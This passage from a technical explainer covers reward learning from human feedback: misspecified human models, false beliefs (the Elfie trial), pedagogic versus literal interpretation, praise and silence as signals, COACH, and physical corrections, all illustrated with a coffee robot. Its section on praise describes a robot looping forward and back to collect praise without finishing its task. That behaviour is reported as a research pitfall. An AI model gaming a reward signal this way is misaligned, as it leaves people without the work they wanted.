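| Doesn't look ahead | 0.77, 0.22, 0.01 | 0.31, 0.65, 0.04 | Take the detour |

Under the model with random errors, her silence and her stop cancel out exactly, so the robot returns to its priors and sets off across the rug again. Under the correct model, the robot concludes from the two signals together that she wants the coffee and cares about the rug. It learns more than it could from a single stop by someone who looks ahead, which would leave B and C at odds of two to one.

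Chan and colleagues simulated robots that mistook a person's bias for random noise by modelling her as a Boltzmann chooser. These robots sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs about her values than if they had ignored her behaviour and kept their priors. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward nearby because the larger one lay beyond her planning horizon. The robot inferred that the larger reward couldn't be worth much more to her.

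The robot doesn't need a perfect account of the person's bias. In many cases, a robot that knew the kind of bias but not its strength learned much more than one that assumed the errors were random. A robot that modelled short-sightedness with the wrong mathematical form also did better than one that ignored it.

Ghosal and colleagues are more hopeful about treating bias as noise. When simulated people were both short-sighted and inclined to judge by the most intense moment, the default β of 1 gave a regret of 0.37, on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 is no better than acting at random. Fitting β reduced this to 0.11, close to the 0.05 achieved with the true model of the biases. But fitting β did not help with optimism, and it helped only slightly, and not significantly, with emergency stops by short-sighted people.

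The two sets of results are compatible. Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10, which makes a robot highly confident in its inferences, so some of the harm they report may come from overconfidence. A lower, fitted β keeps the robot from relying too heavily on a biased person's feedback, but it can't recover the extra information in the pattern of bias. Both studies rely on simulated biases, and nobody knows how closely real users match them.

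### Acting on a false belief

A person who chooses well can still mislead the robot if she is wrong about what her options lead to. The Boltzmann formula should then ground each option in the trajectory she expects, which may differ from the one the robot would follow. Since the robot can't observe her beliefs, it has to average over the ones she might hold.

Suppose that under A there is a 0.25 chance that the person wrongly thinks crossing would harm the rug. If she does, she values crossing at −2 and stops the robot with probability 0.88, as she would under B. If she doesn't, she stops it with probability 0.12. The overall probability of a stop under A is then 0.31. After one stop, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, so A is nearly twice as probable as it is when the robot rules out false beliefs.

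After a single stop, a designer could get the same figures by lowering β to 0.52 and leaving beliefs out of the model. The models with and without beliefs give different figures once the robot tries the rug again on later mornings, because a false belief lasts, while a random slip seldom happens three times in a row.

| Robot's model of the person | A, B, C after one stop | A, B, C after three stops |
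|---|---|---|
| Random errors only, β = 0.52 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.09, 0.61, 0.30 |
| 0.25 chance of a lasting false belief under A, β = 1 | 0.45, 0.37, 0.18 | 0.37, 0.42, 0.21 |

A robot that treats the person's belief as noise becomes more certain each time she stops it, although the later stops add little new information. If the robot accounts for her belief, A never falls below about 0.37, however often she stops it and however reliable she is.

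Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that false beliefs affect feedback on multi-step tasks. Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 participants (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, 2026). They kept the goal the same for everyone and changed what people believed about the ground.

Participants helped plan a route for a character called Elfie the Elf, who had to fetch a cookie from the far side of a grid without falling into holes. For each of 20 maps, measuring 6 by 12 tiles, the researchers computed the best route on firm ground and the best route on slippery ground, where Elfie had a one-in-three chance of sliding into a hole from any tile beside it. The firm-ground route passed close to the holes, while the slippery-ground route kept away from them.

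All participants saw pictures of dry grass and of ice, and the researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two settings. Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge and on a route away from it. They also drew a route of their own. These answers gave the researchers a baseline.

A second random draw decided which message each participant read next. The safe message described stable tiles on which Elfie wouldn't slip even at an edge. The danger message described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Both messages described the ground without recommending a route, to reduce the chance that people would simply follow orders. Participants then rated the risk again and played three games in random order, with five scored rounds of each:

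- In the comparison game, they picked the better of two routes.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to new positions.
- In the off game, they placed up to five obstacles. Each one interrupted Elfie's plan at that point and made her find a new route from there.

The researchers scored the feedback by how closely the resulting routes resembled the slippery-ground routes rather than the firm-ground ones. They estimated how much of the message's effect on feedback came from changing the perceived risk of slipping (the indirect effect) and how much did not (the direct effect). Risk ratings and feedback scores are in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean that the safe message lowered the score.

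| | Grass setting | Ice setting |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the safe message on perceived risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Change in feedback for each unit of perceived risk | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect, with 95% interval | −0.593 (−0.920 to −0.292) | −0.327 (−0.547 to −0.149) |
| Direct effect | −0.475 | −0.662 |

Both intervals for the indirect effect exclude zero, so people who thought the ground was safer gave feedback that sent Elfie closer to the holes. A robot that correctly modelled the ground as firm but ignored people's beliefs about it would have wrongly inferred that the cautious participants preferred long routes.

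Only the messages were randomly assigned, so the evidence that beliefs affected feedback depends on statistical controls. Perceived risk accounts for a little over half of the total effect in the grass setting and about a third in the ice setting. The rest may be due to beliefs that one rating didn't capture, or to participants guessing what the experimenters wanted.

Shaheen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three games or between the two settings. They conclude that switching to another type of feedback won't remove the problem. That seems likely, but finding no significant difference doesn't show that the effects are equal. The interval for the difference between grass and ice, from −0.641 to 0.102, is consistent with a sizeable gap.

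The trial also differs from life with a robot. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan, so they had no chance to discover that a belief was wrong. The messages were blunter than most real misunderstandings, and nearly all the participants belonged to one university. The off game is the most relevant to reading a shutdown signal, but it did not have a true off switch, because Elfie replanned and went on to the cookie. The results show that beliefs affect where people interrupt a plan, but the trial did not test whether beliefs affect a decision to end the task in the same way.

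If a designer suspects that people hold a false belief, it may sometimes help to show them what the robot did instead of what it plans to do. Ghosal and colleagues point out that someone who compares two finished trajectories doesn't have to predict anything, so false beliefs about how the world works shouldn't affect her answer. The Elfie comparisons, by contrast, were between plans. But Shaheen and colleagues caution that a worried user may never let the robot try the action that would prove her wrong.

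### Beliefs about what the robot can do

Even how a person compares recorded behaviours can depend on what they expect to happen afterwards. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, discuss a car that can drive along the edge of a cliff or take a longer road inland. The cliff road is better for a car that drives perfectly, but a car that copies the demonstrated path with small errors could fall.

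Reward-learning systems usually model a person's comparison of clips either by adding up the rewards within each clip or by scoring each action as if the agent will behave perfectly from then on. Dandekar and colleagues instead score each action on the assumption that the agent will then behave as the person expects. The score is the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than the agent's average behaviour in that situation. In their model, the probability of preferring a clip follows the Boltzmann formula, with the sum of these scores in place of the reward.

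A small example shows why the person needs accurate beliefs about the agent. A safe action has a payoff of 0, and a risky one leads to a point where the agent either wins or loses. If the trained agent will lose more than half the time, the person should prefer the safe action. A person who overrates the agent will choose the risky action and teach it to take a gamble it usually loses, while one who underrates a capable agent will teach it to give up a gain.

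People therefore shouldn't always judge clips as though the agent were perfect, and experiments with simulated labellers support this. Agents usually performed best when the labellers' beliefs about the agent were closest to a theoretical ideal, which depends on the best behaviour that training can produce from the available comparisons. Perfect behaviour is the right assumption if the agent can represent any behaviour and learns from unlimited, error-free comparisons. Dandekar and colleagues also found that simple prompts about the agent's abilities significantly changed human participants' preferences.

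The person might stop the coffee robot because she expects it to spill, even though she doesn't mind wheels on the rug. If she is right, her stop is good evidence that this robot shouldn't cross, and the designer needn't correct for anything. If an engineer later fits a lid to the cup, her stop no longer applies. A robot that recorded it as "the rug must stay clean" will keep taking the detour, whereas one that recorded her expectation of a spill could try the rug again or ask her about it.

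### What behaviour alone can't settle

If the coffee drinker has reward function A but firmly believes that crossing harms the rug, she values crossing at −2, the detour at +1 and stopping at 0. These are the same values as under B, so she will stop, push or ignore the robot with the same probabilities as someone who needs a clean rug. The robot initially assigns a probability of 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 to this mistaken person and 0.2 to B. As long as her belief lasts, her behaviour can't change the ratio of these two probabilities, even though crossing is actually worth +2 to her and −2 to someone with B.

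A wrong guess about reliability can also reverse the robot's conclusion about what the person wants. The Boltzmann formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, which stays the same if both change sign. A person who wants a clean rug and chooses well therefore behaves exactly like one who wants a dirty rug and reliably chooses badly.

The second explanation is hardly more complicated to write down than the first, though most people would dismiss it as perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann made the general case in their 2018 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. A robot needs some assumption about how people's choices relate to their wishes, and preferring simple explanations doesn't supply it.

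Some errors in the model of the person do less damage than others, as Skalse and Abate discuss in *Misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). A wrong β is fairly harmless if the robot has unlimited data on one kind of feedback. If the true β is 1 and the robot assumes 5, a robot that has learned every choice probability exactly will infer rewards one fifth of their true size but in the right order, and it will still choose the right behaviour. The harm that Ghosal and colleagues found arises because real robots learn from a handful of choices. The size of the inferred rewards also matters when a robot combines several kinds of feedback, because a β that is too high for one kind gives that kind too much weight.

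False beliefs about the effects of actions are more serious because they can change the order of the rewards, and more data won't correct this. Shaheen and colleagues cite Gong and Zhang (2020), who found that a robot that ignores biased beliefs can infer the opposite of what the person wants. Gong and Zhang's method estimates the person's beliefs together with the reward function.

Designers can restore a unique answer, or at least narrow the range, by adding assumptions. If they assume that people do better than chance, β must be positive, which rules out the reversed explanation. If they assume that a person's reliability or bias is the same across tasks, they can measure it where the reward is known and apply the result to other tasks. They can also assume that her beliefs are accurate in certain situations, such as after she has seen the robot cross the rug without leaving a mark. Any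 of these assumptions could be false, so designers should write down which ones the robot relies on.

### Checking the model of the person

The usual test is to fit the model on some of a person's feedback and see how well it predicts the rest. Psychologists compare theories of choice in the same way. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 competition in which entrants received people's choices between 90 pairs of gambles and had to predict choices between new pairs. Models that drew on psychology generally beat standard machine learning. With more than 10,000 pairs, a neural network with no built-in theory did better than every existing psychological model, but a mixture of classic theories matched it with far less data. A designer with a few dozen button presses has an amount of data much closer to the 90 pairs, and should start with a simple model based on known habits of choice.

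It helps to hold out a whole task or reward function, as Ghosal and colleagues did in their user study, instead of random items from the same task, because a β that fits one situation by luck will then predict poorly in another. The designer can also repeat a question on different days to distinguish random errors, which should vary between days, from a bias or a false belief, which should produce the same mistake each time.

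Good predictions don't prove that the robot has the right reward function. Ghosal and colleagues found that, in some of their simulations with extremely short-sighted people, the Boltzmann model fitted the behaviour closely and gave a stable β across tasks. The robot still couldn't pick out the true reward function, because all the candidates they sampled fitted about equally well. The mistaken coffee drinker is similar, since a model based on B would predict everything she does.

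The most direct remedy is to ask people what they believed. The Elfie trial asked participants to rate the likelihood of a slip on a five-point scale, and included an always-safe route to check that they could tell safety from danger. A household robot could ask, "How likely did you think I was to mark the rug?" A high rating from someone whose rug was never at risk would make the mistaken version of A more probable. People don't always know or report why they acted, and the direct effects in the trial suggest that one question can miss much of the explanation. But the robot needs only a modest amount of information, because the person's behaviour doesn't distinguish these explanations.

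## Deciding whether the person is acting or teaching

A reliable person with accurate beliefs may push a robot to get it off the rug now or to teach it something about rugs. The designer has to decide which to assume before the robot can use the push.

### The recursion and the ranking

Milli and Dragan match each kind of person with a robot. A literal robot applies Bayes' rule assuming the person is literal. A pedagogic person works out what this robot would conclude from each signal and favours signals that lead it to the truth. A pedagogic robot applies Bayes' rule assuming the person is pedagogic. The recursion could continue with a person who informs the pedagogic robot, a robot that models that person, and so on.

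To compare the pairings, Milli and Dragan write U(H, R) for the payoff that person H and robot R share. This can be the reward the robot goes on to earn, or the accuracy of its guess about the reward function. With H0 and R0 for the literal person and robot, and H1 and R1 for the pedagogic ones, they prove that

U(H1, R1) ≥ U(H1, R0) ≥ U(H0, R0) ≥ U(H0, R1)

The proof takes one step per inequality. The pedagogic robot, R1, is the best response to the teacher, H1, so no other robot does better with her. The teacher does at least as well with the literal robot, R0, as the literal person, H0, does, because she chose her behaviour to suit that robot. R0 is the best response to H0, so R1 can't do better than R0 with a literal person. The proof requires only that the teacher improve on literal behaviour, not that she teach perfectly.

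Every step of the proof compares values of the same U, so the proof works only if the person and the robot share a payoff. A flatmate who misreports his preferences to get the robot for himself raises his own payoff and may lower the one the robot is working for. The middle inequality can then fail.

When the payoff is shared, the literal robot's worse result, U(H0, R0), is at least as good as the pedagogic robot's worse result, U(H0, R1). A designer who mainly wants to limit the damage from a wrong assumption therefore has reason to prefer the literal robot. But the ranking gives only the order of the payoffs, not how much payoff is lost by ignoring real teaching.

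### The rug example with a teacher

Suppose the robot is heading for the rug and the person can stop it, push it towards the detour or do nothing, with β = 1 for a literal person. A teacher chooses each signal with probability proportional to the fourth power of the belief a literal robot would then place on the truth. (This is a Boltzmann choice with β = 4 and the logarithm of that belief as the reward.)

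If B is true (the rug must stay clean), the literal robot would give B a probability of 0.27 after a stop, 0.44 after a push and 0.01 after silence. The fourth powers of these are about 0.005, 0.036 and almost zero, so the teacher pushes the robot 88 percent of the time and stops it 12 percent. If C is true (the errand is unwanted), she stops the robot almost every time. If A is true (the rug does not matter), she leaves the robot alone 91 percent of the time, pushes it 8 percent and stops it 1 percent.

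The pedagogic robot combines these figures with the priors. The last column is for a robot that treats a teacher and a literal person as equally likely.

| Signal | A, B, C if the person is teaching | A, B, C at even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.06, 0.19, 0.75 | 0.22, 0.23, 0.55 |
| Push towards the detour | 0.25, 0.75, 0.00 | 0.41, 0.57, 0.02 |
| Nothing | 1.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 |

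A push now gives B a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.44 under the literal reading, and a stop gives C 0.75, compared with 0.41. Each signal is more specific because a teacher who wanted a clean rug would seldom use the off switch to convey that.

These gains depend on how strongly the person favours signals that teach well. If she chooses signals in proportion to the belief itself, instead of its fourth power, a push gives B only 0.37. This is less than under the literal reading, because a person who teaches this weakly picks poor signals more often than a literal person does. A designer who wants to use the pedagogic reading therefore also has to estimate this power.

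The example also illustrates the ranking. The next table gives the probability that the hypothesis the robot considers most likely is true.

| | Literal robot | Pedagogic robot |
|---|---|---|
| The person is teaching | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| The person is literal | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The payoffs fall in the order that Milli and Dragan proved. For any one person, though, the pedagogic robot gains 0.12 over the literal robot if she is teaching and loses only 0.03 if she isn't. It would guess better on average if more than about 21 percent of people taught exactly as the model assumes. On these figures, the ranking alone is a weak argument for the literal robot.

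Overconfidence is a more serious problem than the lost accuracy. After any single signal, both robots do the same thing next. They stay off after a stop, take the detour after a push and cross after silence, so the harm comes later. Suppose the person doesn't want the errand done and isn't teaching. On Monday she fails to press anything, as a literal person would about 11 percent of the time under C, and from Tuesday she stops the robot every morning. The literal robot gives up the errand after two stops.

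The pedagogic robot needs four stops, even if it treats each morning as a separate lesson. Because it interpreted Monday's silence as a teacher's approval, it gave B and C a combined probability of less than two in a million, while the literal robot still gave them nearly 4 percent.

### Testing the two readings on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested their ranking on data from an experiment in *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). Sixty people, recruited online and paid two cents a point, moved through grids that had a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which made eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which one applied, and the robot had to infer it from their path.

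One group earned points only for their own moves. The researchers told the other group that a learner would see their demonstration and then act in a different grid, and that they would also receive the learner's points. People in the second group were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. The loops earned no points, but they showed the learner which tiles were safe.

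*Showing versus doing* reports two experiments in which people systematically changed their demonstrations when teaching. Standard reward-inference algorithms learned better from these demonstrations, even though the algorithms assume the person is just doing the task.

Milli and Dragan then compared the two robots. The pedagogic robot guessed significantly less accurately with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers, as the ranking predicts. But even with teachers, for whom it was designed, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant. It did better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, so its poor result with real teachers came from how they differed from the model.

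People told to teach don't always do so. The literal model described 89.7 percent of the literal group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better description of only 70 percent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a teaching group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot should still have been the more accurate of the two. Milli and Dragan conclude that people also departed from the model in other, unidentified ways, and that these reduced the literal robot's accuracy less too. This is their main reason for calling the literal robot the safer choice.

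They also tried to repair the pedagogic robot by giving it a model that mixed the two kinds of behaviour at each step. The mixture predicted the teachers' moves far better than either pure model, yet the robot's guesses did not improve. One model can predict behaviour better than another and still be worse for inferring its causes. In a small example they constructed, one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does. According to their tables, the worse predictor gives the true causes a higher probability, about 0.15 against 0.125. Testing models on held-out feedback can therefore favour the wrong one. When the designer knows the true reward function in a calibration task, checking whether the robot recovers it is a better test.

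The experiment covers demonstrations in one kind of grid, and the pedagogic reading has done better in other settings. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) asked people to act as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A guide could instruct a tourist to pick a particular mushroom, such as the spotted red one, or describe the mushrooms, for example by saying that blue ones are bad. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see and then zero, one or three unknown patches. Guides mostly gave instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions when there were more.

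This pattern lets a learner infer how far ahead the speaker was thinking. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that estimates both the reward function and the speaker's horizon, meaning the number of decisions the advice is for. They tested it on 2,772 pieces of advice from 99 participants. Tourists in future patches would have earned an average of 0.94 with this listener, compared with 0.79 with one that interpreted the words literally, and 0.83 and 0.91 with two that assumed a fixed horizon. Its result was even slightly better than that of a listener that was given the number of patches each tourist would visit, apparently because people didn't follow the theory perfectly.

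The mushroom guides were explicitly told to help, and they chose from menus of messages whose meanings the listener knew. A push on a robot's arm has no such known meaning. The literal reading remains the better default for a push or a button press from someone whose intentions are unclear, but a robot that takes spoken advice has good reason to consider what the advice was for. For example, "go round today" and "keep the rug clean" call for the same route this morning, but only the second gives the robot much information about which route to take tomorrow.

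### Praise and scolding as messages

A robot that tries to collect as much praise as possible can end up never finishing its task. Suppose someone gives the coffee robot +1 for each of the five steps it takes along the detour, and nothing when it steps back. Delivering the coffee earns 5 points and ends the errand, but stepping forward and back 20 times earns 20. Even if she takes off half a point for every backward step, the robot still earns 10 points this way, twice as many as for delivering the coffee.

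MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) note in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* that earlier researchers had observed such loops, which they call positive reward cycles. People usually don't foresee the loop, because they mean the praise as a comment on the step the robot has just taken.

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a virtual animal-training task to separate these two uses of praise. Under one model, teachers expect the learner to maximise its rewards. Under the other, teachers expect it to treat each reward or punishment as information about whether the action was right. In one experiment, people gave feedback on isolated actions, and in another, they gave feedback to an animal that learned over time. Both experiments supported the second model. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards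 and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, extended the comparison and reached the conclusion in their title.

This mismatch can prevent people from teaching even simple tasks. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes earlier work in which people failed to teach standard learning algorithms to follow a trail across a nine-square grid. Human learners, by contrast, try to work out what the teacher means. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (2021), Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one if it communicates the same thing.

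### Feedback that depends on what the robot usually does

Praise also depends on what the teacher expects. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and the dog then behaved that way for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, which avoided the green squares but wasn't the shortest.

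Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 for severe punishment to +50 for high praise. Every group saw the dog take the same first step from the same square in the third round, but the average rating for that step was +9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback tracks an action's advantage over the robot's usual behaviour. In the rug example under B, stopping is worth 0, crossing −2 and the detour +1. If the robot normally crosses, stopping has an advantage of +2 and deserves praise. If it normally takes the detour, stopping has an advantage of −1 and deserves a scolding. A robot that ignored its usual behaviour would treat the praise and the scolding as contradictory.

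The advantage also explains why teachers stop giving feedback as a robot improves. Once the robot always takes the detour, taking it again has an advantage of 0. A robot that interprets the lack of feedback as lost approval may unlearn what the person has just taught it.

The dog experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. An alright dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of 0, yet people punished it, and their ratings of it did not differ significantly from their ratings of the good dog. They may have been comparing the dog's behaviour with what they wanted as well as with what it had done before.

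The team built the advantage into a learning method called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each action the robot adjusts the parameters θ that control its behaviour by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a | s) / π(a | s)

Here f is the feedback, α sets the size of the adjustment, and π(a | s) is the probability that the robot takes action a in situation s. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which θ must change to make that action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π corrects for common actions getting more feedback. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the method converges to behaviour that no small change can improve.

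A version of COACH for real robots also allows for reaction time, since people usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train five behaviours on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds from noisy images. But COACH changes the robot's behaviour directly and doesn't infer a reward function, so it doesn't show whether feedback on the detour concerned rugs or unwanted coffee.

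### What a trainer's silence means

Trainers who give praise and punishment may also use silence as a signal. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Something from Nothing*, model a trainer who first judges whether an action was right, with an error rate ε, and then decides whether to respond. She withholds praise from an action she thinks right with probability μ+, and withholds punishment from one she thinks wrong with probability μ−. The probability of silence is then

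- (1 − ε) × μ+ + ε × μ− after a right action
- ε × μ+ + (1 − ε) × μ− after a wrong action

Suppose a trainer who mainly praises has an error rate of 5 percent, with μ+ = 0.1 and μ− = 0.9. She is silent after 14 percent of right actions and 86 percent of wrong ones, so her silence is evidence of about six to one against the action. If the two values are swapped, as for a trainer who mainly punishes, silence is evidence of about six to one in favour. If both values are 0.1, silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions and carries no information.

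Loftin and colleagues ran three studies in which people trained a virtual animal, robot or arrow to chase away approaching objects. They sorted the training sessions by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the right actions and more than half of the wrong ones.

| Trainer's habit | What silence suggests | Sessions, first two studies | Sessions, third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praises and punishes | Little | 93 | 446 |
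| Mainly praises | The action was wrong | 125 | 59 |
| Mainly punishes | The action was right | 6 | 4 |
| Seldom responds | Little | 3 | 10 |

The researchers recruited some of the first two groups through dog-training communities, where praise without punishment is a common method. The third group came from an online labour market. In both samples hardly anyone used silence to approve, so a robot that treats silence as contentment would usually be wrong about trainers who mainly praise. But these trainers had buttons for both praise and punishment. Someone whose only button is an off switch can't praise, and her silence is closer to that of a trainer who mainly punishes.

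A robot can estimate a trainer's habit during tasks where it already knows the right action, but it has to keep checking because trainers sometimes change strategy. In the first study, 84.7 percent of sessions ended with the strategy they began with. Of the 64 sessions that began mainly with praise, 10 ended with both praise and punishment. Loftin and colleagues also estimated that trainers made errors at a rate of 8.5 percent in the first two studies and 3.4 percent in part of the third, though they could measure this only where the trainer had responded. Some participants said they had pressed the wrong button or mistimed their response.

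### How teachers choose signals

In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) studied how people would help a robot learn if the interface didn't restrict their choices. They showed 34 people six videos of a cleaning robot and a robot arm at early, middle and late stages of learning, and asked them after each one how they would help. From the 204 answers they built a framework called TOSS, for triggers, objectives, signals and strategies. A trigger is the behaviour that prompts someone to step in, an objective is what they want to change, a signal is what they do about it, and a strategy is their wider plan.

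Some viewers judged the robots against the task and others against the robots' own earlier attempts, which fits the dog experiment. Their signals included praise and punishment, corrections, demonstrations and facts about the room. Some said they would hold back feedback to let the robot explore or to avoid disturbing something it had learned. Others wanted to add a sensor or remove some of the vases. If the robot assumes a person can only push it, stop it or stay silent, it will record someone moving a vase as having done nothing.

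Hilpert and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. The viewers never taught a robot, and one researcher did most of the coding, so the study is better evidence of which behaviours belong on a designer's list than of how often people would show each one.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* studies what feedback an ideal teacher would choose. The teacher knows the true reward function and makes no errors, so each piece of feedback rules out some candidate reward functions. A program, HSCOT, first picks the environments that together can rule out the most candidates, then picks feedback within them in the same way. At each step, it chooses the option that adds the most to what its earlier choices rule out.

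*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* tests this in simulation on 50 plain grids and 50 with lava, holding out a fifth of each for evaluation. Robots given feedback chosen by HSCOT performed as well as possible on the new plain grids and almost as well as possible on the new lava grids. Robots given the same amount of randomly chosen feedback did worse, whatever its type. The paper also finds that the best type of feedback depends on how much is available. With only five items, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate reward functions, because each one implicitly rejects many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons ruled out the most, because they can rank any two trajectories.

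The robots in these tests did not reason about why the teacher had picked each item, so the improvement came entirely from better teaching. This supports Milli and Dragan's suggestion that designers might do more good by making robots easier to teach than by making them infer more from what people do. A real teacher doesn't know her reward function as a list of numbers and can't search through thousands of possible lessons. But a robot could use a similar method to suggest scenes worth showing her, such as a house with a rug instead of another bare kitchen.

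### Signs that a person is teaching

A single signal gives very little evidence about whether the person is acting or teaching. In the rug example, the probability that the person is teaching starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.41 after a stop, 0.42 after a push and 0.57 after silence. A designer has to look at patterns across many signals and at the circumstances.

The most basic condition for teaching is that the person thinks the robot can learn. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 papers on teaching robots. In some, a robot's gaze or scripted reactions led people to exaggerate their actions and change their timing even though the robot wasn't learning. Conversely, someone who has never seen a robot change its behaviour has little reason to teach it. A designer should therefore consider what the robot appears to be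 doing as well as what it is doing.

Effort that brings no immediate benefit is more direct evidence of teaching. A literal person has no reason to loop over safe tiles, or to walk the robot round the rug when it was already going that way. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in action*, point out that pauses, repetition and exaggeration take on special meaning when both sides understand that an action is a demonstration. In a home, though, a person may pause only because the phone rang. A pause is stronger evidence of teaching if the person repeats it at the same point on different days.

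Feedback that fades as the robot improves also suggests teaching, but tired people give less feedback too. One way to distinguish teaching from fatigue is to have the robot deliberately make a small, harmless mistake. Loftin and colleagues cite an earlier study by Knox and others in which forcing a learner to make mistakes could restore feedback after trainers had reduced it. If a person responds to the mistake and then goes quiet again, fatigue is a poor explanation for the silence.

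The designer can also fit both models to a person's behaviour in tasks with a known reward function. In Milli and Dragan's data, the pedagogic model fit better for 70 percent of the people told to teach and about 10 percent of the others. Starting from even odds, the probability that someone had been told to teach would rise to 0.87 if the pedagogic model fit better and fall to 0.25 if the literal model did. These rates come from a single experiment, so a designer should measure them again for their own robot.

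For a cleaner test based on the same experiment, the designer can tell some users that the robot is learning from them, truthfully tell others that learning is switched off, and give both groups the same tasks. If both groups push and stop the robot in the same way, the designer has no evidence of teaching and should keep the literal reading. If some signals differ between the groups, a pedagogic model might be worth testing for those signals.

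## Reading a physical correction

A robot arm has to respond to a push within milliseconds, whatever the push means. Engineers therefore treated pushes as a control problem long before anyone used them to infer a reward function. The newer methods add learning to the older controllers.

### A push as a disturbance

Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe the traditional responses. An arm can resist the push and hold to its plan, or go limp and let the person guide it. The most common method, impedance control, is a compromise in which the arm yields like a damped spring. A simple version sets the torque at the joints to

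u = K × (q_plan − q) + B × (v_plan − v)

where q and v are the joints' positions and speeds, q_plan and v_plan are the planned ones, K is the stiffness of the spring and B is the damping. The further someone pushes the arm from its plan, the harder it pushes back.

This protects the person, but when they let go, the arm returns to the same plan. If it is carrying a mug too high above a table, they have to hold it down the whole way. The arm learns nothing from the push, just as the coffee robot learns nothing from a power fault. Learning nothing is correct when somebody brushes past the arm by accident.

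### From a push to a preferred trajectory

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, kept the spring but let the arm change its plan. They describe each trajectory ξ by a list of features Φ(ξ), such as its height above the table or its distance from a laptop. The person's reward for a trajectory is θ·Φ(ξ), the sum of the features multiplied by their weights θ. Only she knows the weights. Any push reduces her reward by λ times its squared force, since she would rather not have to push.

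In theory, the robot could work out the ideal response by treating θ as a hidden part of the world and every push as evidence about it. Computing this is too slow for a moving arm, so Bajcsy and colleagues simplify the problem in three ways. The robot plans as though it were about to learn the true value of θ, so it never acts just to learn θ or relies on the person to move it. It keeps one best estimate of θ instead of a full probability distribution. It also works with whole trajectories instead of individual forces.

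The last of these requires a rule for turning a brief push into a trajectory. The robot bends its planned trajectory ξ_R in the direction of the push:

ξ_H = ξ_R + μ × A⁻¹ × U

U contains the force at the moment of the push and zeros at all other times. μ sets how far the plan bends, and the matrix A determines the shape of the bend. Suppose the plan has five points, all 30 cm above the table, and the person pushes down at the third. With a common choice of A that links each point to its neighbours, and a suitable μ, the heights become 30, 25, 20, 25 and 30 cm. The start and end stay fixed. If A did not link the points, only the third would move, and the plan would have a sharp dip.

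The robot then assumes that the person prefers ξ_H to ξ_R, but it doesn't have to assume that ξ_H is her ideal. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) explicitly treats a correction as a comparison between the corrected path and the one it replaced. In 876 corrections from 120 people, these comparisons were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal.

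### Deriving the update

With β = 1, the Boltzmann model gives the probability that the person asks for ξ_H:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / Z(θ)

The λ term stands for her effort, because a larger bend takes a harder push. Z(θ) adds up the numerator over every trajectory she could have asked for, which the robot can't do in real time. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate it by expanding the exponent around the planned trajectory, and arrive at

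log P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ θ·[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)] − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²

The effort term doesn't contain θ, so it has no influence on which weights fit best. For the prior, they use a bell curve centred on the current estimate θ̂, whose logarithm is −‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α plus a constant. Adding the two logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to θ to zero gives

Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R) − (θ − θ̂) / α = 0

and therefore

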